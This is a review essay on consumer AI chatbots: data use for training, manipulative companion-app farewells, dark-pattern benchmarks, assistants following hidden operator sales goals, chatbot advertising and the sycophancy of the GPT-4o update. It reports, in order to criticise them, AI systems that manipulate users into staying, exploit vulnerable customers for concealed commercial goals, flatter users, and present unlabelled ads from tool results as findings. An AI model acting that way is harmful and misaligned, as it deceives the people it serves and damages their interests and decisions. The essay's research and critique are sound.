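Personal data is harder to control than actions because users can't see a company store or reuse it. King and colleagues therefore read 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked policies and help pages, to examine what six American companies disclose about their consumer chatbots. Most of the documents dated from May 2025, but the team also considered a later change at Anthropic. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default.

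Their summary table compares the companies on several other practices:

| Company | Clear way to opt out of training | Keeps chats indefinitely | Personalisation based on chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

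Some of these entries are less certain than they look. King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in the table, but they write in the text that Google offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon's privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice in its chatbot's interface. All six companies, including those marked "No" for indefinite retention, appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

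The privacy documents were hard to use even for the researchers, who needed six of them to understand OpenAI's practices. Nearly every company disclosed practices in its secondary documents that were missing from its main privacy policy, so a customer who read the main policy carefully could still miss what happens to their chats.

Chats can also reveal more than a form or a search query would. Someone asking for medical advice may name a disease and explain how they caught it. Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and addresses, from chats before training. Four appear to train on children's chats, although Google does so only if teenagers opt in.

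Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless the organisations opt in. So companies can run a chatbot without training on every customer's conversations, at least when the customers have bargaining power.

The argument for the consumer default is that everyone benefits from better models. ChatGPT's setting was labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and Microsoft argued that varied conversations help Copilot to serve different languages and cultures. Opt-in, which King and colleagues recommend, has a real drawback, since many people might enjoy the improvements without contributing. But the benefit is spread across all users, while the person who confided something bears most of the risk if it leaks, and leaving the setting unchanged is weak evidence that they accept that risk.

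Anthropic used to train only on chats from people who had opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training on their chats, after which they couldn't keep using Claude without choosing. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues describe it as a move to training by default. Requiring a choice weakens the effect of inertia only if the screen doesn't preselect an answer.

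The same setting determines how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is five years if users allow training and 30 days if they don't. Users can change their minds later, and Anthropic won't use a deleted conversation in future training. The changes cover only new or resumed chats and don't apply to commercial services.

The main finding still held in late 2026. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless the user opts out. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Opt-out routes and retention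 periods can change at any time, so the table is best read as a record of 2025.

Opting out of training also leaves a lot untouched:

- **Staff access:** OpenAI allows authorised staff to view content for purposes that include user support and legal matters. Opting out removes only the purpose of improving models. The company also states that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers.
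- **Feedback:** Rating an answer can create a separate record. According to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), companies keep feedback data for three to ten years even if the user deletes the account.
- **Court orders:** In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including those that users had deleted.
- **Past training:** Deleting a chat doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.
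- **Leaks:** Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users had appeared online. No privacy setting can reliably recall a picture once it is public.

Personal data is safest when the company doesn't keep it. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training. When King and colleagues wrote, OpenAI deleted these chats after 30 days and Google after three.

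Memory complicates this advice. Copilot and ChatGPT both remembered details across conversations by default, and Zhu and colleagues want agents to store users' goals and values as well. *Verification Without Distrust* recommends lasting corrections, which also require memory, so users can't fully have both these corrections and a chatbot that forgets everything they tell it. A reasonable compromise is a memory that users can read, correct and delete item by item, with a separate choice about whether their data is used for training.

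Studies of privacy policies show what companies disclose, not what they do, but they can still show what makes companies revise their commitments. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked 11 providers in five countries up to August 2025 and extracted more than 3,000 sentence-level edits to their policies. Product launches and regulatory action were the main drivers of these changes.

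### Whether a chat interface gives real control

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that much of the control chatbots seem to offer is an illusion. Chatbots seem to offer more control than any settings menu because people can type whatever they like, reject an answer and ask for another. The paper defines agency as people's ability to direct their interactions with AI, judge the results and shape how companies develop it, and it criticises chatbots on the first two counts.

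A chatbot usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine lists sources that may disagree. Users don't see how the chatbot chose what to include or what it left out. Chatbots also rarely invite users to challenge an answer. They tend to end by suggesting what to do next, which gives users options but treats the answer as settled. Users who object have to work out how to phrase the objection, and objecting may not change the answer much.

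Asking a different chatbot may not help either. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from several families all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. This is the strongest part of their argument, because users can't choose an alternative that no product offers.

The rest of the argument can be disputed. A user can ask a chatbot for the best case against its answer with one short sentence and no special skill. Search engines also rank and omit sources. Many people can describe what they want in words but would never find the right menu or write a spreadsheet formula, so a chat interface may give them more real control. Giving a single answer is also a design choice, since a chatbot could show two conflicting answers side by side, as Herrmann's principle of variance suggests.

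The word "illusion" is also too strong in one respect, because many users seem to have noticed that they lack control. In *Verification Without Distrust*, users found chatbots useful but hard to steer. If chatbots had convinced them that they were in charge, they should have reported a strong sense of control. However, while people can notice that a chatbot ignored their correction, they can't easily notice a viewpoint it never mentioned.

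Ghosh and colleagues base their argument on a synthesis of other research, so it doesn't establish how much control users lose by using a chatbot instead of another tool. An experiment could give people the same task with a chatbot, a search engine and a specialised tool, then compare how many alternatives they considered and whether their corrections changed the result. Changing the result isn't enough on its own, because a chatbot that changes its answer after every objection is easy to steer but may agree with users when they are wrong.

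## Persuasion, manipulation and designs that prolong use

An AI assistant inevitably influences what its users do next, for example when it recommends a hotel or asks a follow-up question. A demand that AI should not manipulate people therefore needs a way to tell which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Persuasion gives people reasons relevant to a choice and lets them judge for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by exploiting loneliness or hiding a fact they would want to know. A dark pattern, a term that dates from 2010, is a design that steers users against their own interests or intentions, usually to the provider's profit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 240 popular mobile apps in which 95% had at least one dark pattern and the average app had more than seven.

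Manipulation and dark patterns overlap, but each can occur without the other. Someone can manipulate a friend through guilt with no designer involved. A subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel is a dark pattern, but it works by making cancellation inconvenient and doesn't impair the customer's judgement.

### Three hard cases

Companion apps offer AI characters for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) look for replies that invoke an emotion such as guilt, come after a clear signal that the user is leaving, and try to override the decision to leave. If a user says they are going to bed, the reply "Please don't leave, I need you!" meets all three conditions. The reply "I'll miss you. Sleep well" arguably meets the first two but not the third, because it lets the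 user go.

Kran and colleagues' benchmark is stricter because it also counts replies that may misinform users about a chatbot's capacity for emotion. By that standard, even the gentle goodbye is suspect. It could mislead someone who has come to believe that the character suffers, but is less likely to mislead someone who chose a romantic story and presumably knows that it is fiction.

A shop's AI assistant that recommends the shop's own brand of trainers is easier to defend, because customers expect this and can allow for the bias. It is no longer defensible if the assistant presents itself as a neutral adviser, or uses something the customer told it in confidence to pressure them. Favouring its maker's product is harder to defend in a general-purpose assistant, because people who ask it to name the best chatbot expect an impartial answer.

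The last case is a reminder that the user asked for. A language app that nags someone at eight every evening goes against what they want at that moment, but it follows a plan they made and can cancel. The reminders become a dark pattern if they continue after the user switches them off. The same reasoning could even excuse a clingy farewell. A learner who had told a tutor bot to keep them talking for half an hour might be glad to read "You're leaving already?" An auditor therefore needs to know what the user asked for, because the wording alone can be misleading.

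### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied farewells because people often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking.

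The team audited six popular apps like this:

1. They opened a new account or conversation.
2. GPT-4o, playing a human user, made small talk until the two sides had exchanged four pairs of messages.
3. The user's side then sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now".
4. Two of the researchers read the app's reply and decided whether it used any of six manipulative tactics.

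They did this 200 times per app, for a total of 1,200 farewells. The paper calls these "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real and no person was trying to leave.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

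The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the team included as a contrast because they expected it to behave well. Across all six apps, the figure is 31%. The differences between the apps are more informative than either average, since PolyBuzz users were more than four times as likely as Chai users to get a manipulative reply.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the character (21%), demanded an answer (20%), tempted the user with a reason to stay (16%), used the language of physical restraint (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). The two coders agreed almost perfectly, so the categories are clear, but outsiders might hesitate to call a reply like "You're leaving already?" manipulation.

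De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with US adults to test whether the tactics work. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, although the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the chat, or continue for up to ten minutes.

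In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using it and the company's liability. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to leave the app | Perceived liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 | 58.0 |
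| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 | 63.8 |
| Physical restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 | 65.8 |
| Emotional neglect ("I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 | 75.7 |

The well-known claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the curiosity hook. People who got it sent about 16 times as many messages as people who got the neutral reply. The paper's figure is lower because it reports the increase over the neutral group. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye, and the hook kept people for another 82 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave.

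All five tactics prolonged the conversation, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger. Curiosity explained the extra messages, words and time after the hook. Anger explained extra messages and words after all five tactics, but no extra time, probably because angry people sent quick, short replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained none of the increases. Neither did enjoyment, which undercuts the defence that people stay because they are having fun. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, and again it raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

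The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75%, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the participant responded politely, and one person whom the character had "grabbed" offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

The cruder tactics carry risks for companies. Physical restraint raised the intention to leave by 28 points and emotional neglect by 24, and both raised perceived liability by about 18. The curiosity hook did the company no detectable harm on any measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Customer displeasure therefore gives a company reason to drop the cruder tactics and keep the curiosity hook, which works best. The liability ratings deserve less weight than the others because participants put the company's liability at 58 even after a neutral goodbye, and answers to the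 two liability questions agreed so poorly that the team had to analyse them separately.

### An early benchmark of dark patterns

While the audit covered finished apps, DarkBench, also from 2025, tested the language models that companies build into such products. Kran and colleagues sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other AI systems judge whether each answer contained a dark pattern. On average, the judges found dark patterns in 48% of answers.

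| Category | What counts | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting the chatbot as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the maker's own products | 29% |
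| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% |

The rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have replaced all 14, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026, so these rates describe only older models.

These figures needed careful reading even in 2025. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users met them. The judges were models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and some of the models they rated came from their own companies. The Google judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's models. Human experts also reviewed the samples. The team had no access to system prompts, the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which could make a product either better or worse than the model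 alone.

One of the categories, harmful generation, also doesn't fit the definition of a dark pattern well, because a user who asks for a fake news story and gets one has not been steered. But leaving it out lowers the overall average only slightly, to 47%.

Kran and colleagues write that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Brand bias ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. But a designer's intention can't be inferred from a model's answers alone, and a model might favour ChatGPT simply because the web pages it was trained on mention ChatGPT so often.

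### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem because the researchers planted the commercial motive themselves. They looked at the assistants that businesses put on their websites. The business, or operator, writes instructions that the customer can't see. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When the operator's instructions told the model to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

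The full experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers asked a model 20 times which of two options it would recommend in an everyday decision, and kept the scenario only if the model had a clear preference.
2. They made the other option the operator's secret goal.
3. They wrote a customer message that disclosed a vulnerability (distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask) and a matching message that stated the opposite.
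4. They collected replies without a goal and with the goal in four versions: stated plainly, stated with an order to hide it, presented as approved company policy, or backed by points for success.
5. Two judge models marked whether each reply pushed the goal, and whether it used the customer's situation as a lever.

With 540 scenarios and 15 models, this produced 619,600 replies. The main measure is the targeting effect:

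*targeting effect* = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*V* is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that exploit what they disclosed, and *C* is the same share for the matching customers. The subscript 1 means that the assistant had a goal, and 0 means that it did not. Suppose a goal raises exploitation from 2% to 20% among customers short of money, and from 1% to 9% among customers with plenty. The effect is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. We subtract the 8 points because an assistant with a goal may exploit any disclosure, including a remark that money is no object.

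Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. The nine open models, whose files anyone can download, pushed the chosen option in 13.9% of replies when given no goal and 54.1% when the goal was stated plainly. Their targeting effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for distress. Lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask produced no positive effect. The newest Gemini model in the test had the largest effects mentioned, at 21.6 points for lack of money and 19.4 for distress.

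The models adapted their pitch to the customer's weakness. They mostly told customers short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment, and offered anxious customers relief. When the instructions presented the goal as company policy, the models used that policy as an argument in some replies. In one of these, the model talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

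OpenAI's newer models did much better. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3%, but it exploited customers' lack of money less often than their having plenty of it, and it advised one customer who was short of money against buying the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The older GPT-4.1-mini behaved like the open models. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, even when the customer's supplier writes them.

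Jiang and colleagues then asked whether an outsider who sees only the conversation, such as a consumer agency, could detect the exploitation. Small models trained to distinguish exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk were 79% accurate given only the reply, and 83% accurate given the customer's message as well. Guessing would give 50%, and general-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors missed more cases among vulnerable customers than among others, perhaps because comforting and manipulative sentences use many of the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were not in their training data.

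Showing that the operator was responsible is harder, because models sometimes push an option without being given a goal. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the detectors scored 53 on models that were not in their training data, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two human readers correctly attributed 56% and 66% of a small sample of such cases. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the detectors' score to 84. Until auditors have detectors like these, they may be able to show that an assistant exploited a customer but not that the business told it to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals.

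Each scenario is synthetic, with one message, two options and a goal that contradicts the model's own advice. The results therefore provide little evidence about a shop assistant whose product is a good choice. The model's advice is also only a baseline and could be wrong for a given customer.

The study also did not measure what customers did. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that fills part of that gap. When GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective, people's odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful. But in another cited study, with 10,101 participants, a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so nobody can use a 20-point targeting effect to calculate how many customers would be misled.

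### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives general-purpose chatbots a sales motive too. OpenAI set out its plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January. Ads would go to adults in the US on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier, Go, and would appear below relevant answers. The company made several promises:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and clearly labelled.
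- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can switch off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, or pay for a version without them.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

People on the free tier can also opt out of ads, OpenAI explains, if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's system chooses ads based on the context and intent of the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about suitable topics. If personalisation is on, it also uses some signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions. The advertising system therefore processes the conversation, although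 advertisers don't read it.

Other companies have made similar choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official documents as of May. The usual format was a labelled ad separate from the answer. Google's ads could appear above or below AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some markets within them. Meta said it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms. No company had publicly documented an open auction for ad places inside the generated text.

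However, ad formats are moving closer to the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let people click on an ad and chat with a business-sponsored agent. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format to be tested while ChatGPT generates an image. An OpenAI advertising executive says in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company wants ads to be "very native", meaning that they fit in with the content around them. OpenAI also prohibits ads that could pass for part of ChatGPT. It can do both, but the better an ad fits the conversation, the more users depend on its label to recognise it as an ad.

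A sponsored agent resembles the shop assistant in the earlier example. Anyone who clicks on an ad knows at first who they are dealing with, and the promise of independence applies to ChatGPT's own answers. The main question is therefore what the sponsor may tell the agent to do with a customer's worries.

OpenAI has changed its rules on advertising and sensitive subjects. In January it said that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during the test. By August the rules had changed four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The 20 November version, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), has separate rules for what companies may advertise and where ads may appear. Approved advertisers in the US can promote products such as dietary supplements, health insurance, credit cards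 and personal loans.

Ads are still barred from conversations that reveal that the user or someone close to them has a sensitive health condition, or that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The January wording excluded health as a topic, while the new wording mostly concerns the person's situation, so a general question about vitamins may now be eligible for ads. However, the policy now expressly protects people in distress or short of money, the two groups that most assistants exploited in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. This protection depends on OpenAI's system recognising those people reliably.

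OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise about time spent, because users who feel that ChatGPT is selling to them may leave. But more conversation creates more places for ads. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that the conflict between users' trust and advertising is the real challenge for "an advice system".

In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had no impact on the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment also thought well of the advisers that misled them.

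Companies can test effects on revenue far more easily than effects on users. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising system in Microsoft's Copilot that first looks for moments when an ad is unlikely to harm the user's experience, then picks the ads. In a 20-day experiment, the system raised a standard revenue metric by 22% and ad coverage by 74%, but neither figure measures whether users got what they needed.

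### What independent tests of advertising find

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study by outside researchers, examined 7,583 results pages with an overview and found no ads inside the overviews. Only 2.2% of the pages had a search ad anywhere. Most of the searches were for information or trending topics, so the study doesn't show what people see when they are shopping.

Other tests put the sales motive in a model's instructions. Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up by testing 12 models and looking for things that ordinary users could do about it. The best short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. Asking for a table is enough, probably because a side-by-side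 comparison makes it hard to favour the more expensive flight. This remedy is easy to use, but it helps only people who already suspect a bias.

An ad can also reach an AI agent without reaching the user. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) examined tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Some of these tools insert paid ads into their results, and the model then selects what to pass on to the user. Such ads are rare, appearing on 0.57% of 101,363 open endpoints. But only 9.3% of these ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and most of their links hid the destination. Without a label, even an agent designed to be honest may present an ad as a finding. Pouryousef and Montazer propose a standard marking for each advertised item.

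None of these tests checks OpenAI's central promise that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could test this by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, on accounts with and without ads, and counting how often it recommends that brand. If recommendations rose only for brands that advertise, that would be strong evidence that ads affect the answers, and the evidence would be stronger if the rise appeared only on accounts with ads.

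### Design, training or role-play

When a chatbot pressures a user to stay or pushes a product, the company may have designed it to, training may have produced the behaviour unintentionally, or the user may have chosen a character that behaves that way. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the manipulative farewells arose, or whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

Their results rule out only the simplest explanations. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team picked popular characters at random, so some of the clinginess may come from the characters' personalities, and on Character.ai users create the characters. But Replika, which offers each user a single companion, gave manipulative replies 31% of the time on brand-new profiles, so role-play can't be the whole explanation. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. But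 it differs from the other apps in purpose, sources of income and perhaps underlying model, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

Training can produce unintended manipulation. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to win users' approval learned to target the people most open to manipulation. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

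An experiment on a single app could separate the causes. The tester would run the same model with a neutral character and a possessive one, each with and without the company's hidden instructions, and say goodbye a few hundred times in each condition. If only the possessive character's replies discourage the user from leaving, the cause is role-play. If the neutral character's replies do so only when the instructions are present, the company's design is the cause. If they do so even without the instructions, training is the likely cause, and comparing versions of the model from before and after training on user feedback would help to confirm that. Outsiders can change the character, but they usually need the company's cooperation or a regulator's powers to remove the hidden instructions or compare versions of the model.

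Choosing a character also doesn't mean agreeing to everything the character does. Someone who picks a jealous lover may enjoy the jealousy within the story and still want the app to let them go when they need to sleep. To test for this, a tester could step out of the story and say plainly that they have to leave. If the character carries on with the act after that, the app is overriding the user instead of just playing the part they chose.

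Companies routinely compare versions of a product to see which keeps people using it longer. If a company found this way that clingy farewells lengthened sessions, and kept them for that reason, the manipulation became deliberate at that point, even if it began as a side effect of training. Records of these experiments would show whether the manipulation was deliberate better than any number of test conversations could.

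## Whether use leaves people better off

A company that compares two versions of a chatbot has to decide what makes one better. The public frameworks want AI to benefit people, but they offer no test for an individual user. One reasonable definition is that a product benefits someone if their life goes better with it than without it, by standards they would accept on reflection. Nobody can measure that directly, so companies have to choose among rougher measures:

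- **Time spent:** minutes, messages and return visits.
- **Immediate satisfaction:** thumbs-up ratings, or which of two answers people prefer.
- **Task success:** whether the code runs or the complaint gets a refund.
- **Later wellbeing:** mood, loneliness, relationships and satisfaction with life, weeks or months afterwards.

Companies collect usage data and ratings automatically, so they can compare two versions of a product within days. Measuring users' later wellbeing takes repeated surveys and a comparison group, because jobs, illnesses and friends also affect how people feel.

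A chatbot can do better on time spent and user satisfaction but worse on wellbeing. Suppose someone who has quarrelled with their sister asks a chatbot to help them write to her. A candid version drafts the message and asks how the quarrel looked from the sister's side. The user is slightly annoyed, leaves after five minutes and gives it three stars. A flattering version drafts an equally fluent message, says the user did nothing wrong and invites them to describe how badly the sister behaved. The user stays for 20 minutes and gives it five stars. Both versions completed the task, but the flattering one has done worse for the user's wellbeing if they then decide not to send the message and the two are still not speaking a month later.

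### How training on approval can reward agreement

The flattering version is sycophantic, and a company can produce such a model without wanting to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In a simplified version with two signals, the total reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wU*

where *Q* is a score for quality, *U* is a score for how much users like the answer, and *w* is the weight on users' approval. Say the candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and the flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order flips at 0.4, so a modest change in the weight can reverse what the model learns.

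A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, which is why companies want to train on it. But people also press thumbs-down on answers they didn't want to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

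The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't verify this explanation.

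Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model, and they seemed to like it. That test recorded ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which measure satisfaction and engagement but not what happened to people afterwards. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process did not test for sycophancy.

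The update's results were good, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. The promise about blocking releases addresses the decision that went wrong. But the sycophancy tests measure the model's answers rather than how users are doing weeks later, which nothing else on OpenAI's list measures either.

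Users' approval had helped cause this problem, but the flattery was blatant enough for people to notice, and their feedback helped OpenAI catch it within days. A milder version might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### Flattery that people rate as good advice

Experiments suggest that people often don't notice milder flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. When people asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 47% higher, or 86% if that figure is in percentage points, as it appears to be. These rates exclude the majority of answers, which took no explicit position.

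The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that each of these posters was in the wrong. The models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

Two experiments then tested how flattering answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read either a flattering or a candid reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, flattery made people more convinced they were right, by about two points in the imagined dispute and one in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. One possible reason is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often.

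In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so flattery caused these differences. But they measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone apologised. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people who felt more certain may have been right.

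Fortune (2026) reports that participants also rated flattering and candid answers as about equally objective. This is a serious problem for any company that relies on ratings, because users can't mark an answer down for being biased in their favour if they can't tell that it is. Surveying more users will reduce random error but won't remove this bias.

### Trials that follow people for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that best separates satisfaction from wellbeing. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Meta model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the results for the warm and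 cold versions.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

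People liked the warm models more and became more attached to them, but were no better off. The estimate for emotional health has a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so warmth had at most a tiny average effect in either direction. The trial compared warm AI with cold AI, and it can't show whether either is better than no AI because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to their low-use comparison group.

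Warmth also became less appealing over time. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, and so overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

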